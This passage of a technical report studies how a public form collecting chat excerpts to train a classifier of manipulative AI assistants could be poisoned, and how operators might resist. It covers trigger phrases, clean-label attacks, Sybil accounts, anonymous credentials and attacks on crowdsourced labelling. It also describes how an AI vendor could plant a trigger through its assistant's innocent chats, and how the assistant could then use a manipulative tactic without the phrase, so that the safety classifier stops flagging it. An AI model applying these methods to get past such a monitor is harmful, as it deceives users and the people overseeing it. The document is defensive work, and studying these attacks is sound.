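As clean data grows without limit, *L* approaches 1 / (1 + *c* / *n*ₚ), which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. In the German experiment, one model needed about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones. The formula is only a hypothesis about the mechanism. It doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes work without any clean data, or why the effect weakens again when poisoned examples become so rare that most training steps include none.

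The language models in these experiments were small, and the researchers constructed the poison themselves. But the operator of a chat-excerpt form could easily create the same contrast by accident. If a rival's ordinary chats about a product enter training labelled "manipulative", the operator's own harmless chats on similar subjects make the product's name stand out as the difference. Adding more harmless chats could make this worse if they lack the name. Chats that include it would help, but the operator doesn't know what to include when the trigger is secret.

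The result also makes it less safe to train a trial classifier on a suspicious batch alone and accept the batch if nothing goes wrong. In the digit experiment, the same 500 images looked far less dangerous when the researchers trained on them without the clean ones.

### How correctly labelled examples can plant a trigger

Careful labelling stops an attacker from passing off a harmful example as harmless, but not from adding a trigger to an example that really is harmless. A labeller would correctly mark that excerpt "harmless". If every training excerpt with the trigger is harmless, the classifier may learn to treat the trigger as a sign of harmlessness. The attacker can then add the trigger to manipulative conversations to try to get them past the classifier. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because every label is correct.

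A trigger may have little effect if the rest of the excerpt already explains the label, as when a product's name appears in a plainly manipulative dialogue. Clarke and colleagues note that earlier researchers solved this problem for images by weakening the natural evidence in each picture. For a chat classifier, therefore, borderline submissions, such as a firm sales pitch that stops just short of manipulation, deserve more suspicion than plainly innocent ones.

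Severi and colleagues tested clean-label attacks in a setting much like a public form. They assumed an attacker who can upload files to a public service like VirusTotal but can't control the labels, which come from scanners' verdicts. In the experiment, the attacker altered harmless Windows files to share a pattern, then gave malware the same pattern.

The training set contained 600,000 files, half of them harmless. When the attacker could change the files' numerical descriptions freely, 6,000 marked files (1%) made a classifier built from decision trees miss more than 97% of the marked malware it had previously caught. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. A neural network failed as badly only when the trigger covered many more features of each file.

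Real files are harder to alter. The researchers wrote a tool that could change only 17 of the classifiers' 2,351 features without, in principle, breaking a program. An attacker who used only those features and had no access to the classifier still got nearly half of the marked malware past it at a 1% poisoning rate. If the attacker also had only a fifth of the training data and chose a less conspicuous trigger, detection of marked malware fell by about 11 percentage points at a 1% poisoning rate and about 40 points at 4% (24,000 files). The marking also broke more than a third of the malware samples tested.

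Shapira and colleagues used a cruder trigger, three extra sections added to each file. They tried to make classifiers trained on about 600,000 files miss 23,400 malware samples, targeting one sample at a time. To make a classifier miss its target every time, they had to poison an average of 7.5% of the training set (about 45,000 files) for a neural network and 8.7% (about 52,000 files) for decision trees. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

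They acknowledged that an attacker would in practice need to upload a few million files, but suggested that the attacker could instead contribute code containing the trigger to a popular public library. Honest developers would then build the library into harmless programs, which other people would upload. A limit on submissions per account would not prevent this, because the attacker submits nothing. The vendor of an AI assistant could do something similar. If the assistant uses an unusual phrase only in innocent conversations, and an operator collects many of those as harmless examples, users will have planted the trigger without knowing it.

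These attacks needed thousands of correctly labelled files, while Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents. Part of the gap probably comes from the labels, since a correct label makes the classifier less likely to rely on the trigger. The triggers differed too. Severi and colleagues built theirs from values that already occurred in harmless files, so honest data could counteract their effect. In another of their tests, on 10,000 PDF files, a 1.5% poisoning rate meant at most 150 poisoned files, yet the classifier caught only 21% of the malicious PDFs that carried the trigger. This hints that the share of poisoned files matters more than their number in attacks of this kind, but the PDF test used a different classifier as well as a smaller training set.

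Planting a trigger in a chat is easier than planting one in a file, because adding an odd phrase to a chat doesn't break it. But Severi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew which features the classifier used, and a person filling in a web form may not even know what kind of model the operator trains.

### Attacks with no trigger phrase

An attacker who wants to get only one message through doesn't need a trigger. In *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation*, Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues (2025) tried to make a classifier miss particular misogynistic comments. They looked for existing training examples that pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer on the target comment, then added those examples again, word for word or paraphrased. On two datasets, a small fraction of added examples could be enough, and performance on other comments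 barely changed. The attack also carried over from one model to another.

Searching for strange phrases would not catch this attack, because the added text closely resembles text the operator had already accepted. Removing exact duplicates would stop word-for-word copies but not paraphrases. The attack requires knowledge of the training examples, which outsiders usually lack. An operator that publishes its training data, or builds mostly on public datasets, loses some of that protection.

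### What outsiders can plant under different intake rules

The operator can limit these attacks by choosing which class submissions can be added to and who labels them. The table shows the main attacks that are still possible through the chat-excerpt form.

| Intake rule | Ways to cause misses | Ways to cause false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes, submitter's label | Manipulative chats with a trigger, labelled "harmless" | Ordinary chats naming a product, labelled "manipulative" |
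| Both classes, operator relabels | Harmless chats with a trigger, correctly labelled | Manipulative chats naming a product, correctly labelled |
| Manipulative only, submitter's label | Indirect attacks only | Ordinary chats naming a product |
| Manipulative only, operator relabels | Indirect attacks only | Manipulative chats naming a product, correctly labelled |

Relabelling makes the most efficient attacks harder. If an attacker needs 250 manipulative excerpts to enter training labelled "harmless", and labellers make that mistake with 2% of manipulative excerpts, the attacker would have to submit about 12,500. But relabelling gives no such protection against an attacker who submits harmless excerpts that contain a trigger.

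Accepting only manipulative examples also prevents that attack, provided the operator uses no text from outsiders in the harmless class. The rule has to cover every channel, because if users can report wrongly blocked text and those reports are added to the training data as harmless examples, an attacker can submit the trigger through the complaints form.

Two indirect attacks remain. One resembles the "red herring" attacks that researchers designed against systems that generated detection rules for computer worms. As Severi and colleagues recount, the attacker puts an irrelevant feature into malicious samples, then leaves it out once the system relies on it. A vendor could likewise submit examples of one manipulative tactic that all contain the same phrase, then have its assistant use the tactic without the phrase. This would probably work only if the vendor supplied most of the examples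 of that tactic, because honest examples without the phrase would otherwise force the classifier to learn the tactic itself. The risk is therefore greatest when a new tactic is known only from a single batch of submissions.

The other attack, dilution, lowers a word's score by adding manipulative excerpts that don't contain it. If a word occurs in 50 of 5,000 manipulative excerpts and 50 of 5,000 harmless ones, adding 5,000 such excerpts lowers its score from 0.5 to 0.33. This doubles the size of the manipulative class, so the operator would probably notice.

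For a form like this one, accepting only manipulative examples and relabelling them gives the best protection against secret triggers. It does little to protect a small product from false alarms, because a rival can still submit truly manipulative chats that name the product. It also discards reports of wrong blocks, which show the operator what harmless conversations the classifier misjudges. Staff could write their own examples of the situations in those reports. That would keep an outsider's exact wording out of the training set, along with any trigger in the punctuation or sentence structure. Souly and colleagues list both kinds of trigger in their review of earlier attacks. A trigger based on the subject of the conversation could survive the rewriting.

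## Limit one party's influence while accepting anonymous submissions

People who report manipulation often have good reasons to stay anonymous. The conversation they report may concern their debts or health, or they may work for the company whose assistant they are reporting. But an operator who can't identify the senders can't tell a hundred users from one rival with a hundred accounts. Companies that collect usage data face the same conflict. According to a talk summary from @Scale, an engineering conference, reporting events without identifying users protects their privacy but lets in fraudulent reports.

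Refusing all anonymous submissions would lose honest reports too, like those that Microsoft received through Tor.

### Why an operator can't rule out Sybil accounts

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gives the standard argument that no open system can reliably prevent one party from posing as many. The paper is about networks of computers that store files or do calculations for one another, but its reasoning also applies to a public form. An operator can get evidence that two accounts belong to different parties from a trusted authority, from its own tests, or from other accounts that vouch for them. Douceur proved limits on the last two.

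A test can only show that two accounts belong to different parties if it demands something one party couldn't do alone. For example, the operator can send each account a random number *y* and ask for two values, *x* and *z*, such that

the last *n* binary digits of hash(*x*, *y*, *z*) are all zero

A hash function's output looks unpredictable, so a sender can only find values whose hash has the required zero bits by trial and error. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected work, while the operator can check an answer with one calculation. But the operator has to set a puzzle that the slowest honest sender can solve in time. An attacker with 100 times that sender's computing power can solve 100 puzzles in the same period and pass as 100 people.

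Even that limit holds only if everyone solves their puzzle at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can use one computer to solve puzzles one after another and register any number of accounts. A form that accepts submissions all year can't have all its senders solve puzzles at once.

Vouching has similar problems. If ten existing members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker with ten accounts can admit as many more as they like. If members test newcomers at different times, an attacker with only one person's resources can also get many accounts accepted. With 1,000 honest members, for example, the attacker can present a different identity to each of 100 groups of ten and gain 100 accounts.

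Without an authority, the operator would need participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests, and more participants vouching for each newcomer than there are bad participants in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for large systems. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that even an authority would need a way to give each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offered none.

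Some systems rely on an authority without acknowledging it. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified computers partly by their IP addresses, and so depended on the organisations that allocate them. He warned that a planned privacy feature of the internet's addressing system would undermine this. An operator who limits submissions per IP address also relies on IP addresses being scarce.

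Limits are still useful despite Douceur's result because they can make each extra identity harder to obtain. How much harder depends on how submissions are collected.

### What each kind of intake costs the sender

An open form costs only the time it takes to write an excerpt, and a language model can write hundreds in minutes.

Limiting each IP address to five submissions a day hardly affects honest senders, except those who share an address with many others in an office or on a mobile network. A rival can still send 20 false excerpts in four days from one address, or in a few minutes by switching addresses.

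Operators can also require senders to solve a computational puzzle or pay a fee for each submission. If a puzzle takes an ordinary phone one minute, a machine 100 times as fast can solve 500 in five minutes, while people with the oldest phones wait longest. A $1 fee is harder to evade, but most people gain nothing by reporting manipulation and won't pay to do it. Card payments also usually reveal the sender's name.

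A verified account requires something like a phone number. Phone-verified Gmail accounts cost only 12 to 15 cents each when Hearn described the market in 2012. An account with the AI service that hosted the conversation would be stronger evidence, because the service could confirm that the conversation took place. However, the service would also learn which customer had complained.

Vouching can be harder for a rival to get around, because they have to deceive a person. A consumer group might vouch for people who have come to it for help. But many honest users know nobody who could vouch for them. One careless voucher could also admit many people, so the operator should limit how many each voucher can admit.

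An anonymous credential lets a sender pass a check once and then submit without giving a name. Honest senders don't have to give up their privacy to pass the check. However, the credential is only as hard to get as the check is to pass. If the check requires a phone number, a rival can still buy phone numbers.

### How a form can accept a token without learning whose it is

The best-established system of this kind is Privacy Pass, which lets a browser prove that it has passed a check without revealing which browser it is. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, divide the work between an attester, which checks the sender, an issuer, which signs tokens, and the site that accepts them. For the chat-excerpt form, it would work like this:

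1. The form asks the sender's browser for a token from an issuer it trusts.
2. The sender passes the attester's check, for instance by logging in to an existing account.
3. The browser makes up a random number, disguises it and sends it to the issuer.
4. The issuer signs the disguised number with its secret key and returns it.
5. The browser removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
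6. The browser submits the number and its signature with the excerpt. The form checks the signature and makes sure nobody has already used that number.

The disguise is simple arithmetic in the version based on RSA, a widely used signature method. The issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. To disguise a number *m*, the browser picks a random *r* and sends

*m*′ = *m* × *r*ᵉ mod *N*

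where "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. The issuer signs by raising *m*′ to the power *d*, which gives *m*ᵈ × *r*. The browser divides by *r* and is left with *m*ᵈ, the signature on *m*.

With toy values of *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a browser that picks *m* = 5 and *r* = 2 sends *m*′ = 7. The issuer returns 28, and the browser halves it to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, so it won't recognise 5 and 14 when the form receives them. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but the disguise works the same way. *Late binding with PQ privacy* (Patton, 2026) explains that no amount of computing power can recover *m* from *m*′.

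If the issuer gives each account up to five tokens a month, it knows how many tokens each account has collected, and the form's operator knows how many have been used in total. Neither can tell which account sent which excerpt.

However, nothing ties a token to the person who obtained it. Davidson and colleagues describe a "hoarding attack", in which many clients collect tokens for one client to spend. They suggest limiting how fast the issuer gives out tokens and comparing where people obtain tokens with where they spend them. For example, if senders collected tokens in 30 countries but spent most of them from one network, somebody was probably pooling them.

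Privacy also depends on who runs each part of the system. If the form's operator is also the attester and issuer, Davidson and colleagues advise against checks that identify the sender, such as an account login, because the operator might use timing or IP addresses to match the login to the submission. Meta (2022) nevertheless issues credentials over a logged-in connection. Its apps, including WhatsApp, later send these credentials with their logs in place of a user ID, so users have to trust Meta not to connect the two steps.

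A separate attester reduces this risk, but the issuer should serve many sites. If it served only the chat-excerpt form, the attester could infer that anyone requesting a token was about to report manipulation. That would be especially problematic if the attester were the AI company that the sender wanted to report.

### One credential for several submissions

One rate-limited credential replaces several single-use tokens. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies such a credential, ARC, which a client can use up to a fixed number of times without anyone linking the uses.

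The issuer certifies a credential that contains a secret number *k*, which only the sender's browser knows. For each submission, the browser picks an unused counter *i*, from 0 to 4 if the limit is five, and calculates a tag:

tag = (*k* + *i*)⁻¹ × *H*(*c*)

Here *c* is a public description of the context, such as "chat form, December". *H* turns it into a point on an elliptic curve, where ordinary computers can multiply easily but can't practically reverse the multiplication. The browser sends the tag with a mathematical proof that shows, without revealing *k* or *i*, that *k* came from a valid credential and that *i* is below five.

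The form stores every tag and refuses repeats. The five counters produce five different tags, so a sixth submission in December would have to reuse one. In January *c* changes, and the sender can submit five more. Because the form can't calculate *k*, tags from the same credential look unrelated.

That protects honest senders but makes cleaning up after an attack harder, because an operator who discovers one false excerpt can't look up the other four that came from the same credential.

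### The state of the standards in 2026

Single-use tokens have a settled specification called Privacy Pass. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published its three core documents in June 2024. The IETF's status page, *Privacy Pass (privacypass)*, lists the two that specify how to issue and present tokens as Proposed Standards and the architecture document as informational.

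ARC didn't get that far. The Privacy Pass working group adopted it on 22 October 2025, according to the document history of *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025). The group stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026 because it had found no attractive version that would keep uses unlinkable against attackers with quantum computers, according to the history of a companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). That draft expired in September.

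Patton's slides explain that a quantum computer could work backwards from a tag to *k* + *i*. Other tags from the same credential would give values that differ by less than the limit, so an attacker with a stored list of tags could group each person's submissions. He suggested such machines might arrive as early as 2029. They could also forge RSA tokens, but they couldn't link old tokens to the people who obtained them, because the disguise doesn't depend on a hard calculation.

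One possible replacement is the anonymous credit token, which Schlesinger and Meunier (2026) describe in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* explains that the issuer can revoke a token by refusing to refund it after use. In principle, the form could withhold refunds for fake excerpts, and a persistent abuser would run out of credit without anyone learning who they were. The proposal was still an individual draft in March 2026, so five single-use tokens per account are the safer choice for a form built now.

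### What a limit per sender costs an attacker

The table assumes that the form accepts five submissions per credential and that a rival can buy credentials for $0.50 each, more than three times the price Hearn reported for phone-verified accounts. It applies these assumptions to the word-score targets calculated earlier.

| Target | False submissions | Credentials | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small product's name, to 0.80 | 20 | 4 | $2 |
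| Well-known product's name, to 0.80 | 124 | 25 | $12.50 |
| Common word, to 0.50 | 500 | 100 | $50 |
| Common word, to 0.80 | 3,250 | 650 | $325 |

If only one false excerpt in five gets through screening and labelling, the cost of attacking the small product rises from $2 to $10. Reducing the limit to one submission per credential raises the cost by the same amount, but stops honest users from reporting a second incident. With a limit of five, each credential would have to cost $250 for the attack to cost $1,000.

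These sums wouldn't deter a company, and other forms of poisoning are cheap too. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other US and foreign agencies, describes attackers buying expired web addresses that public image collections still link to. It estimates that $60 is enough for effective poisoning in some cases.

A limit on each name protects the small product much better than a limit on each sender. The operator could decide that public excerpts labelled "manipulative" may mention a product no more often than its own harmless excerpts do. With five harmless excerpts, the product's word score would then stay at about 0.50, however many credentials the rival bought. More generally, if the two classes are about the same size and the operator allows *a* manipulative mentions for each harmless one, the raw score can't rise much above

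*a* / (1 + *a*)

Allowing twice as many mentions gives a maximum of 0.67, and four times as many gives 0.80.

The operator has to apply the limit after generating variants of the examples. The limit has to cover the names of the product, its maker and any distinctive features. A new product with no harmless excerpts would have an allowance of zero. In any excerpts beyond the allowance, the operator can replace the product's name with a neutral placeholder so that the classifier still learns the tactic.

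This rule also discards some true evidence when a product really is manipulative. That loss is acceptable because a safety classifier should judge what the assistant does in a conversation, not which company made it. More seriously, the rule protects only names the operator thinks to count. Software can extend it to any phrase that is common in public submissions but rare in the trusted set. This would catch some planted trigger phrases, but not a trigger hidden in sentence structure. The 0.50 figure comes from a filter that counts words, so an operator with a neural classifier should test the limit with invented products.

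### Reputation earned over months

Operators can also give more weight to senders who have been right before. CrowdSec, a security company, does this for a shared blocklist of internet addresses. Its software runs on users' servers, detects attacks and reports the addresses they came from. In November 2026, more than 300,000 active installations sent over 60 million reports a day.

CrowdSec counts reports only from installations that have reported accurately for at least six months. At least 50 of them, spread across many networks, must report an address before CrowdSec adds it to its blocklist, and some kinds of attack require many more. CrowdSec weights each report at 100%, 50%, 25% or 0%, depending on its confidence in the detection rule. According to its documentation, it also compares fingerprints of the rules to identify those that users have modified, and ignores reports from them.

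CrowdSec checks its reporters with honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attacks. If a user reports an address and a honeypot later records the same kind of attack from it, the user probably runs a real server and reported a real attack. Wrong reports cause a severe and immediate loss of trust, according to CrowdSec's FAQ.

CrowdSec's rules make false reports much more expensive. If a server costs $5 a month, 50 servers cost $1,500 for six months, and the attacker must also keep submitting accurate reports from them. These rules clearly demand more of an attacker than a limit of five submissions per credential, although CrowdSec's advertised "zero false positives" is a vendor's claim and not a test result.

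CrowdSec's safeguards would be hard to apply to chat excerpts. A hostile server attacks many machines, so many owners can report it, but a manipulative conversation usually has one witness. Someone who has one bad experience will send one report and never build up a track record. CrowdSec accepts leaving attackers who hit only one or two machines off its shared list, but isolated reports may be the most valuable ones for a form meant to discover new kinds of manipulation. Instead of using honeypots, the form's operator could send the reported prompts to the same assistant several times and see whether the behaviour recurs.

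Attackers can also build up a good reputation and then use it to submit false examples. A rival could submit 50 accurate but easy examples, perhaps copied from news stories about manipulative chatbots, before sending 20 false ones. If the operator scores accounts by the simple average of their accuracy, this account would still score 71% after all 20. CrowdSec's sudden penalties would stop it sooner if someone recognised the first false report.

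Reputation scores wouldn't stop a rival who submits correctly labelled manipulative dialogues that name a competitor's product. The rival would gain trust with every submission, because the scores, like statistical models of labeller accuracy, measure how often someone is right and not why they chose those examples.

It is safer to use reputation to decide which submissions staff read first than to decide which ones they skip. According to CrowdSec's answers, members of its top rank can publish without validation. Attackers have a reason to buy or steal an account with that privilege, which is the problem Hearn saw with Google's "trusted partners". The limit on mentions of each name should apply to trusted senders too.

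Keeping a reputation normally means linking a person's submissions, at least under a pseudonym, and several linked excerpts may identify someone whom a single excerpt would not. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), a proposal from engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, tries to avoid this. A site that already knows the user endorses them, and the operator exchanges the endorsement for a credential with a hidden trust level. The operator can raise or lower that level after each use, but learns only whether it passes a chosen test. The operator accepts each endorsement only once, so an abuser can't reuse it to start afresh. Like the credit tokens, this was an individual draft in July 2026, not a standard.

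### Provenance that doesn't name the sender

An operator can keep useful provenance without knowing who anyone is. The NSA guidance recommends logging where data came from and what happened to it afterwards, in a cryptographically signed record that people can add to but not alter. It also recommends storing each permanently changed version as a new entry. For the chat-excerpt form, the log could contain the following:

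| Record | What the operator can do with it | Risk to the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Date of arrival | Find a burst of similar excerpts | An exact time might match the issuer's records |
| Credential batch, such as the week's signing key | Recheck everything that came in with that batch | A small batch leaves few people to hide among |
| Channel, such as the web form or a consumer group | Compare channels, or close one | A small group may know who sent what |
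| Attached evidence | Check that the conversation took place | Screenshots and links may contain names |
| Hash of the original text, linked to its variants | Remove every variant of a false excerpt | Someone who has the text can confirm its submission |

Large batches protect senders but make attacks harder to undo. Suppose staff trace 20 false excerpts to a weekly batch of 125. They must recheck or discard the whole batch, including the other 105 excerpts, which may be honest. Daily batches would narrow the search, but on a quiet day a sender might be one of only a few people. Davidson and colleagues warn that one extra bit in a token can be enough to track a person if the issuer sets it to 1 for that person and 0 for everyone else.

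Staff can verify a submitted excerpt by opening a link to the original conversation, recording that the two match, and then deleting the link. A hash can't replace this check because it proves only that the text hasn't changed since it arrived, not that the conversation happened.

Attackers can also exploit timing. The NSA guidance describes how they could edit Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled copy, so that the copy captures their changes before anyone can correct them. It recommends making attackers keep their changes in place for longer, for example by randomising the order of copying or freezing edits until someone reviews them. The form's operator could similarly keep its training dates private and hold submissions for a few weeks, though holding them helps only if someone examines them during that time.

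The guidance also suggests trusting web data only when many sites agree, for example by showing the same image with the same caption. On an anonymous form, one party can use Sybil accounts to fake agreement among senders. Agreement is better evidence when it comes from channels with different checks, such as the form, a consumer group and the complaints an AI company receives.

Removing names from the log doesn't make the excerpts anonymous. People mention their jobs, towns and families in conversations with an assistant, and their writing style may also identify them. Minutes from an IETF privacy research group record a July 2026 presentation on using language models to identify anonymous people online at scale (IETF, 2026). The operator can reduce this risk by having staff remove personal details before an excerpt enters the permanent log, and by deleting the original once labelling and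 any appeals are over.

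## Weigh labels by how reliable each labeller is

Limits on senders reduce the number of false excerpts, but somebody still has to decide what each excerpt shows. If an operator receives more excerpts than its staff can read, it may use outside labellers, such as paid workers, volunteers or language models, and a rival can apply for that work.

The simplest safeguard is to give each excerpt to several labellers and use the majority label. If each labeller is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority label is right about 90% of the time with three labellers and about 94% with five.

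The operator should also decide who labels each excerpt. If a rival controls 10% of the labellers and the operator assigns three at random to each excerpt, the rival's labellers will form a majority on about 2.8% of excerpts. If labellers can pick their own excerpts, two of the rival's accounts can form a majority on any excerpt they choose.

### Estimating the labels and the labellers together

Majority voting counts a careless labeller as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each labeller is without any known correct answers. They assumed that every item has a true label that nobody observes, and that every labeller has a fixed error table. For a choice between "manipulative" and "harmless", the table records how often the labeller recognises a manipulative excerpt and how often they recognise a harmless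 one.

The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority verdicts, and uses it to estimate each labeller's error table. It then uses the tables to estimate the labels again, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

In this example, five labellers judge seven excerpts as manipulative (M) or harmless (H). A and B are careful, and the other three are careless.

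| Excerpt | A | B | C | D | E | Majority | Chance it is manipulative after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | M | M | H | H | M | 83% |
| 2 | M | M | H | M | H | M | 83% |
| 3 | M | M | H | H | M | M | 83% |
| 4 | H | H | H | M | M | H | 5% |
| 5 | H | H | M | H | M | H | 5% |
| 6 | H | H | M | M | H | H | 5% |
| 7 | M | M | H | H | H | H | 88% |

The majority labels excerpts 1 to 3 manipulative and the other four harmless. By that standard, A and B are each right on all three manipulative excerpts and three of the four harmless ones. With so few votes, it is sensible to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each count, which gives A and B rates of 4/5 (80%) on manipulative excerpts and 4/6 (67%) on harmless ones. C, D and E are each right on one manipulative excerpt and two harmless ones, so their rates are 2/5 (40%) and 3/6 (50%).

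The method then calculates the odds that each excerpt is manipulative. It starts with the overall odds, here 3 to 4, and multiplies them by a factor for each vote:

factor = chance of this vote if the excerpt is manipulative / chance of this vote if it is harmless

On excerpt 7, A and B voted "manipulative", and each of their votes multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.33, or 2.4. The other three voted "harmless", and each of their votes multiplies the odds by 0.60 / 0.50, or 1.2. The odds are therefore 0.75 × 2.4² × 1.2³, or about 7.5 to 1 that the excerpt is manipulative. One round has overturned a three-to-two majority because the three had a poor record on everything else. The next round treats excerpt 7 as mostly manipulative, which improves A and B's record further.

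*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes the method as an approximation of the best possible weighting, which an operator could calculate directly only if it knew the correct answers. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found the method six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting in a test that included adversarial labellers. A simpler weighted vote was slightly more accurate than majority voting, but only when each item had about five to seven labels. With fewer labels, the consensus was too unreliable to identify the bad labellers.

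Some later models estimate how difficult each item is, so that a mistake on a hard excerpt counts less against a labeller than a mistake on an easy one. Others score labellers for spamming, or answering without regard to the content. One simple measure adds the two rates in a labeller's error table and subtracts 1. The result is 0 for someone who tosses a coin or always gives the same answer. In the example, A scores 0.47 and C scores −0.1, so C's votes give the operator almost no information.

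### Collusion and camouflage

All these estimates depend on labellers making independent mistakes. Suppose three colluders and two honest labellers judge the same ten excerpts, all harmless. The colluders mark the same five as manipulative, and the honest labellers get all ten right. Because the colluders are the majority, the first round scores them ten out of ten and the honest labellers only five. Further rounds make this worse because the method gives the colluders more weight. The method counts their agreement as accuracy, just as antivirus firms counted copied verdicts as confirmation.

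A single attacker can also succeed by being patient. If a labeller is right with probability *p* whichever label is correct, their vote has a weight of

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and the method adds up the weights on each side. A labeller who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39. An attacker who answers honestly until their estimated accuracy reaches 95% can therefore outvote two ordinary honest labellers, whose weights add up to 2.77, on the one excerpt that matters.

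The attacker wins narrowly, with a 54% probability for their answer if both labels were equally likely beforehand. An operator who accepts a label only when its probability is above 90%, and sends the rest to staff, would catch it. Capping everyone's assumed accuracy at 90% would also work here, because it limits the attacker's weight to 2.20. Neither rule would stop two such attackers judging an excerpt with one honest labeller, which is another reason to assign excerpts at random.

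To submit 20 false labels and stay 95% accurate, the attacker has to supply 380 correct ones. That used to take days of work, but a language model can now do most of it.

Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that this kind of disguise requires no knowledge of other people's answers. It works because an error table can't record that a labeller is accurate except about one product. The operator could estimate a separate table for each product, but if a labeller has judged only two or three excerpts about a small product, there is too little evidence to estimate one.

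### How many labels attackers changed

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, designed an attack against the Dawid and Skene method. Their malicious labellers agree with honest ones on items whose labels they can't overturn, which raises their estimated reliability. They lie on items where the vote is close. The researchers added simulated attackers to three sets of real labels from paid online workers.

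In one dataset, 64 people had classified 2,134 photographs of smiles as genuine enjoyment or not. When 27% of the labellers were malicious, the attack changed nearly half the final labels. Two attackers who labelled 250 photographs each, slightly fewer than the average honest labeller, changed more than 10%. They probably changed the final labels of some photographs they hadn't labelled, because their votes also altered everyone else's estimated reliability. Labellers who answered at random or always contradicted the honest majority had very little effect.

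The attack did far worse on a set of 1,000 tweets that labellers had judged positive or not, changing at most around 2% of the labels. Each tweet had 20 honest labels, compared with about eight for each photograph. More labels per item seem to help, but the tweets may also have been easier to judge, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

These figures overstate what a rival could do through a public form, because Miao and colleagues mostly assumed that the attackers could see every honest label before choosing their own. In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues tested attackers who didn't know how the operator combined votes, but could choose which items to label and looked for ones on which honest people disagreed. When a handful of attackers could see all the honest labels and each labelled half the items, they turned between 11%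 and 55% of correct labels wrong, depending on the dataset. When they could see the honest labels for only 30% of the items, they turned between 0.16% and 1.84% wrong. They also labelled fewer items in that second test, so their lack of knowledge explains only part of the drop. Still, an operator should never show labellers how others have voted before they vote themselves.

Both studies also measured damage across the whole dataset. A rival who cares about 20 excerpts in 10,000 would be satisfied with changing the labels on just those excerpts, which is 0.2% of the total.

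Removing suspicious labellers doesn't solve the problem either. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman designed a method, published in full in 2017, to identify sophisticated attackers. Miao and colleagues object that it classifies people who agree with the majority as normal, so attackers can avoid detection by agreeing on items they don't care about. They didn't test this, but the objection seems sound, because an attacker who labels every other item honestly will look like an unusually good labeller.

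Operators who ask for a score instead of a yes or no face similar attacks. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied 700 texts that 38 people had rated for emotion on a scale from −100 to 100. The system weighted each rater by

ln(everyone's total squared error / this rater's squared error)

where "error" means distance from the current consensus. With 10% of raters malicious, the attack produced an average error of 93.69. That sounds like almost half the scale, but it is a squared error and corresponds to roughly 9.7 points. Such a shift would matter only for excerpts already near the operator's cut-off. When 20% of raters were malicious, they ended up with higher weights than the honest ones.

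Fang and colleagues tested two defences. The first sorts each item's raters by their scores, splits them into groups and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages. This limits the effect of a few extreme raters, but when 30% of raters were malicious, the squared error on a set of temperature forecasts was still 14.57, equivalent to an error of about 3.8 degrees. The second defence removes the raters whose absence would change the results most. It worked better, but the operator had to know how many raters were malicious, which a real operator wouldn't.

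### What gold questions catch

Gold questions don't depend on the majority, because the operator already knows the answers. Suppose one item in ten is a gold question and an attacker can't tell which. Someone who lies on 20 items will lie on at least one gold question with a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

This figure is less reassuring than it looks, partly because it holds only if the gold questions resemble the items the attacker lies about. A rival who lies about only one product will never fail a gold question if none of them mentions that product.

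Second, honest people fail gold questions too. An honest labeller who is right 80% of the time and judges 400 items will see about 40 gold questions and get about eight wrong. A rival who lies on 20 of 400 items and answers the rest correctly will get about two wrong. If the operator ranks labellers by their gold scores, the rival will rank higher. The operator has a better chance of catching the rival by checking what the errors have in common, because two mistakes about the same product, both in the same direction, are more suspicious than eight scattered ones.

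Chen and colleagues tested their attackers on ten gold questions. The attackers scored higher than honest labellers on two of the four datasets (87% against 80%, and 91% against 79%) and lower on the other two (75% against 84%, and 74% against 84%). A quality check that removes the lowest scorers might therefore have stopped some attackers, but a large share would have looked like reliable labellers.

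Attackers can also work together to identify gold questions. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser extension that turns each question into a short fingerprint and sends it to a shared server. The server counts how often each question appears and flags the ones that are probably gold for users. Gold sets are small because experts have to write the answers, so each gold question appears more often than an ordinary one. Suppose an operator wants three labels for each of 10,000 excerpts, and gold questions make up a tenth of what labellers see. With 50 gold questions, each appears about 67 times, while each ordinary excerpt appears three times.

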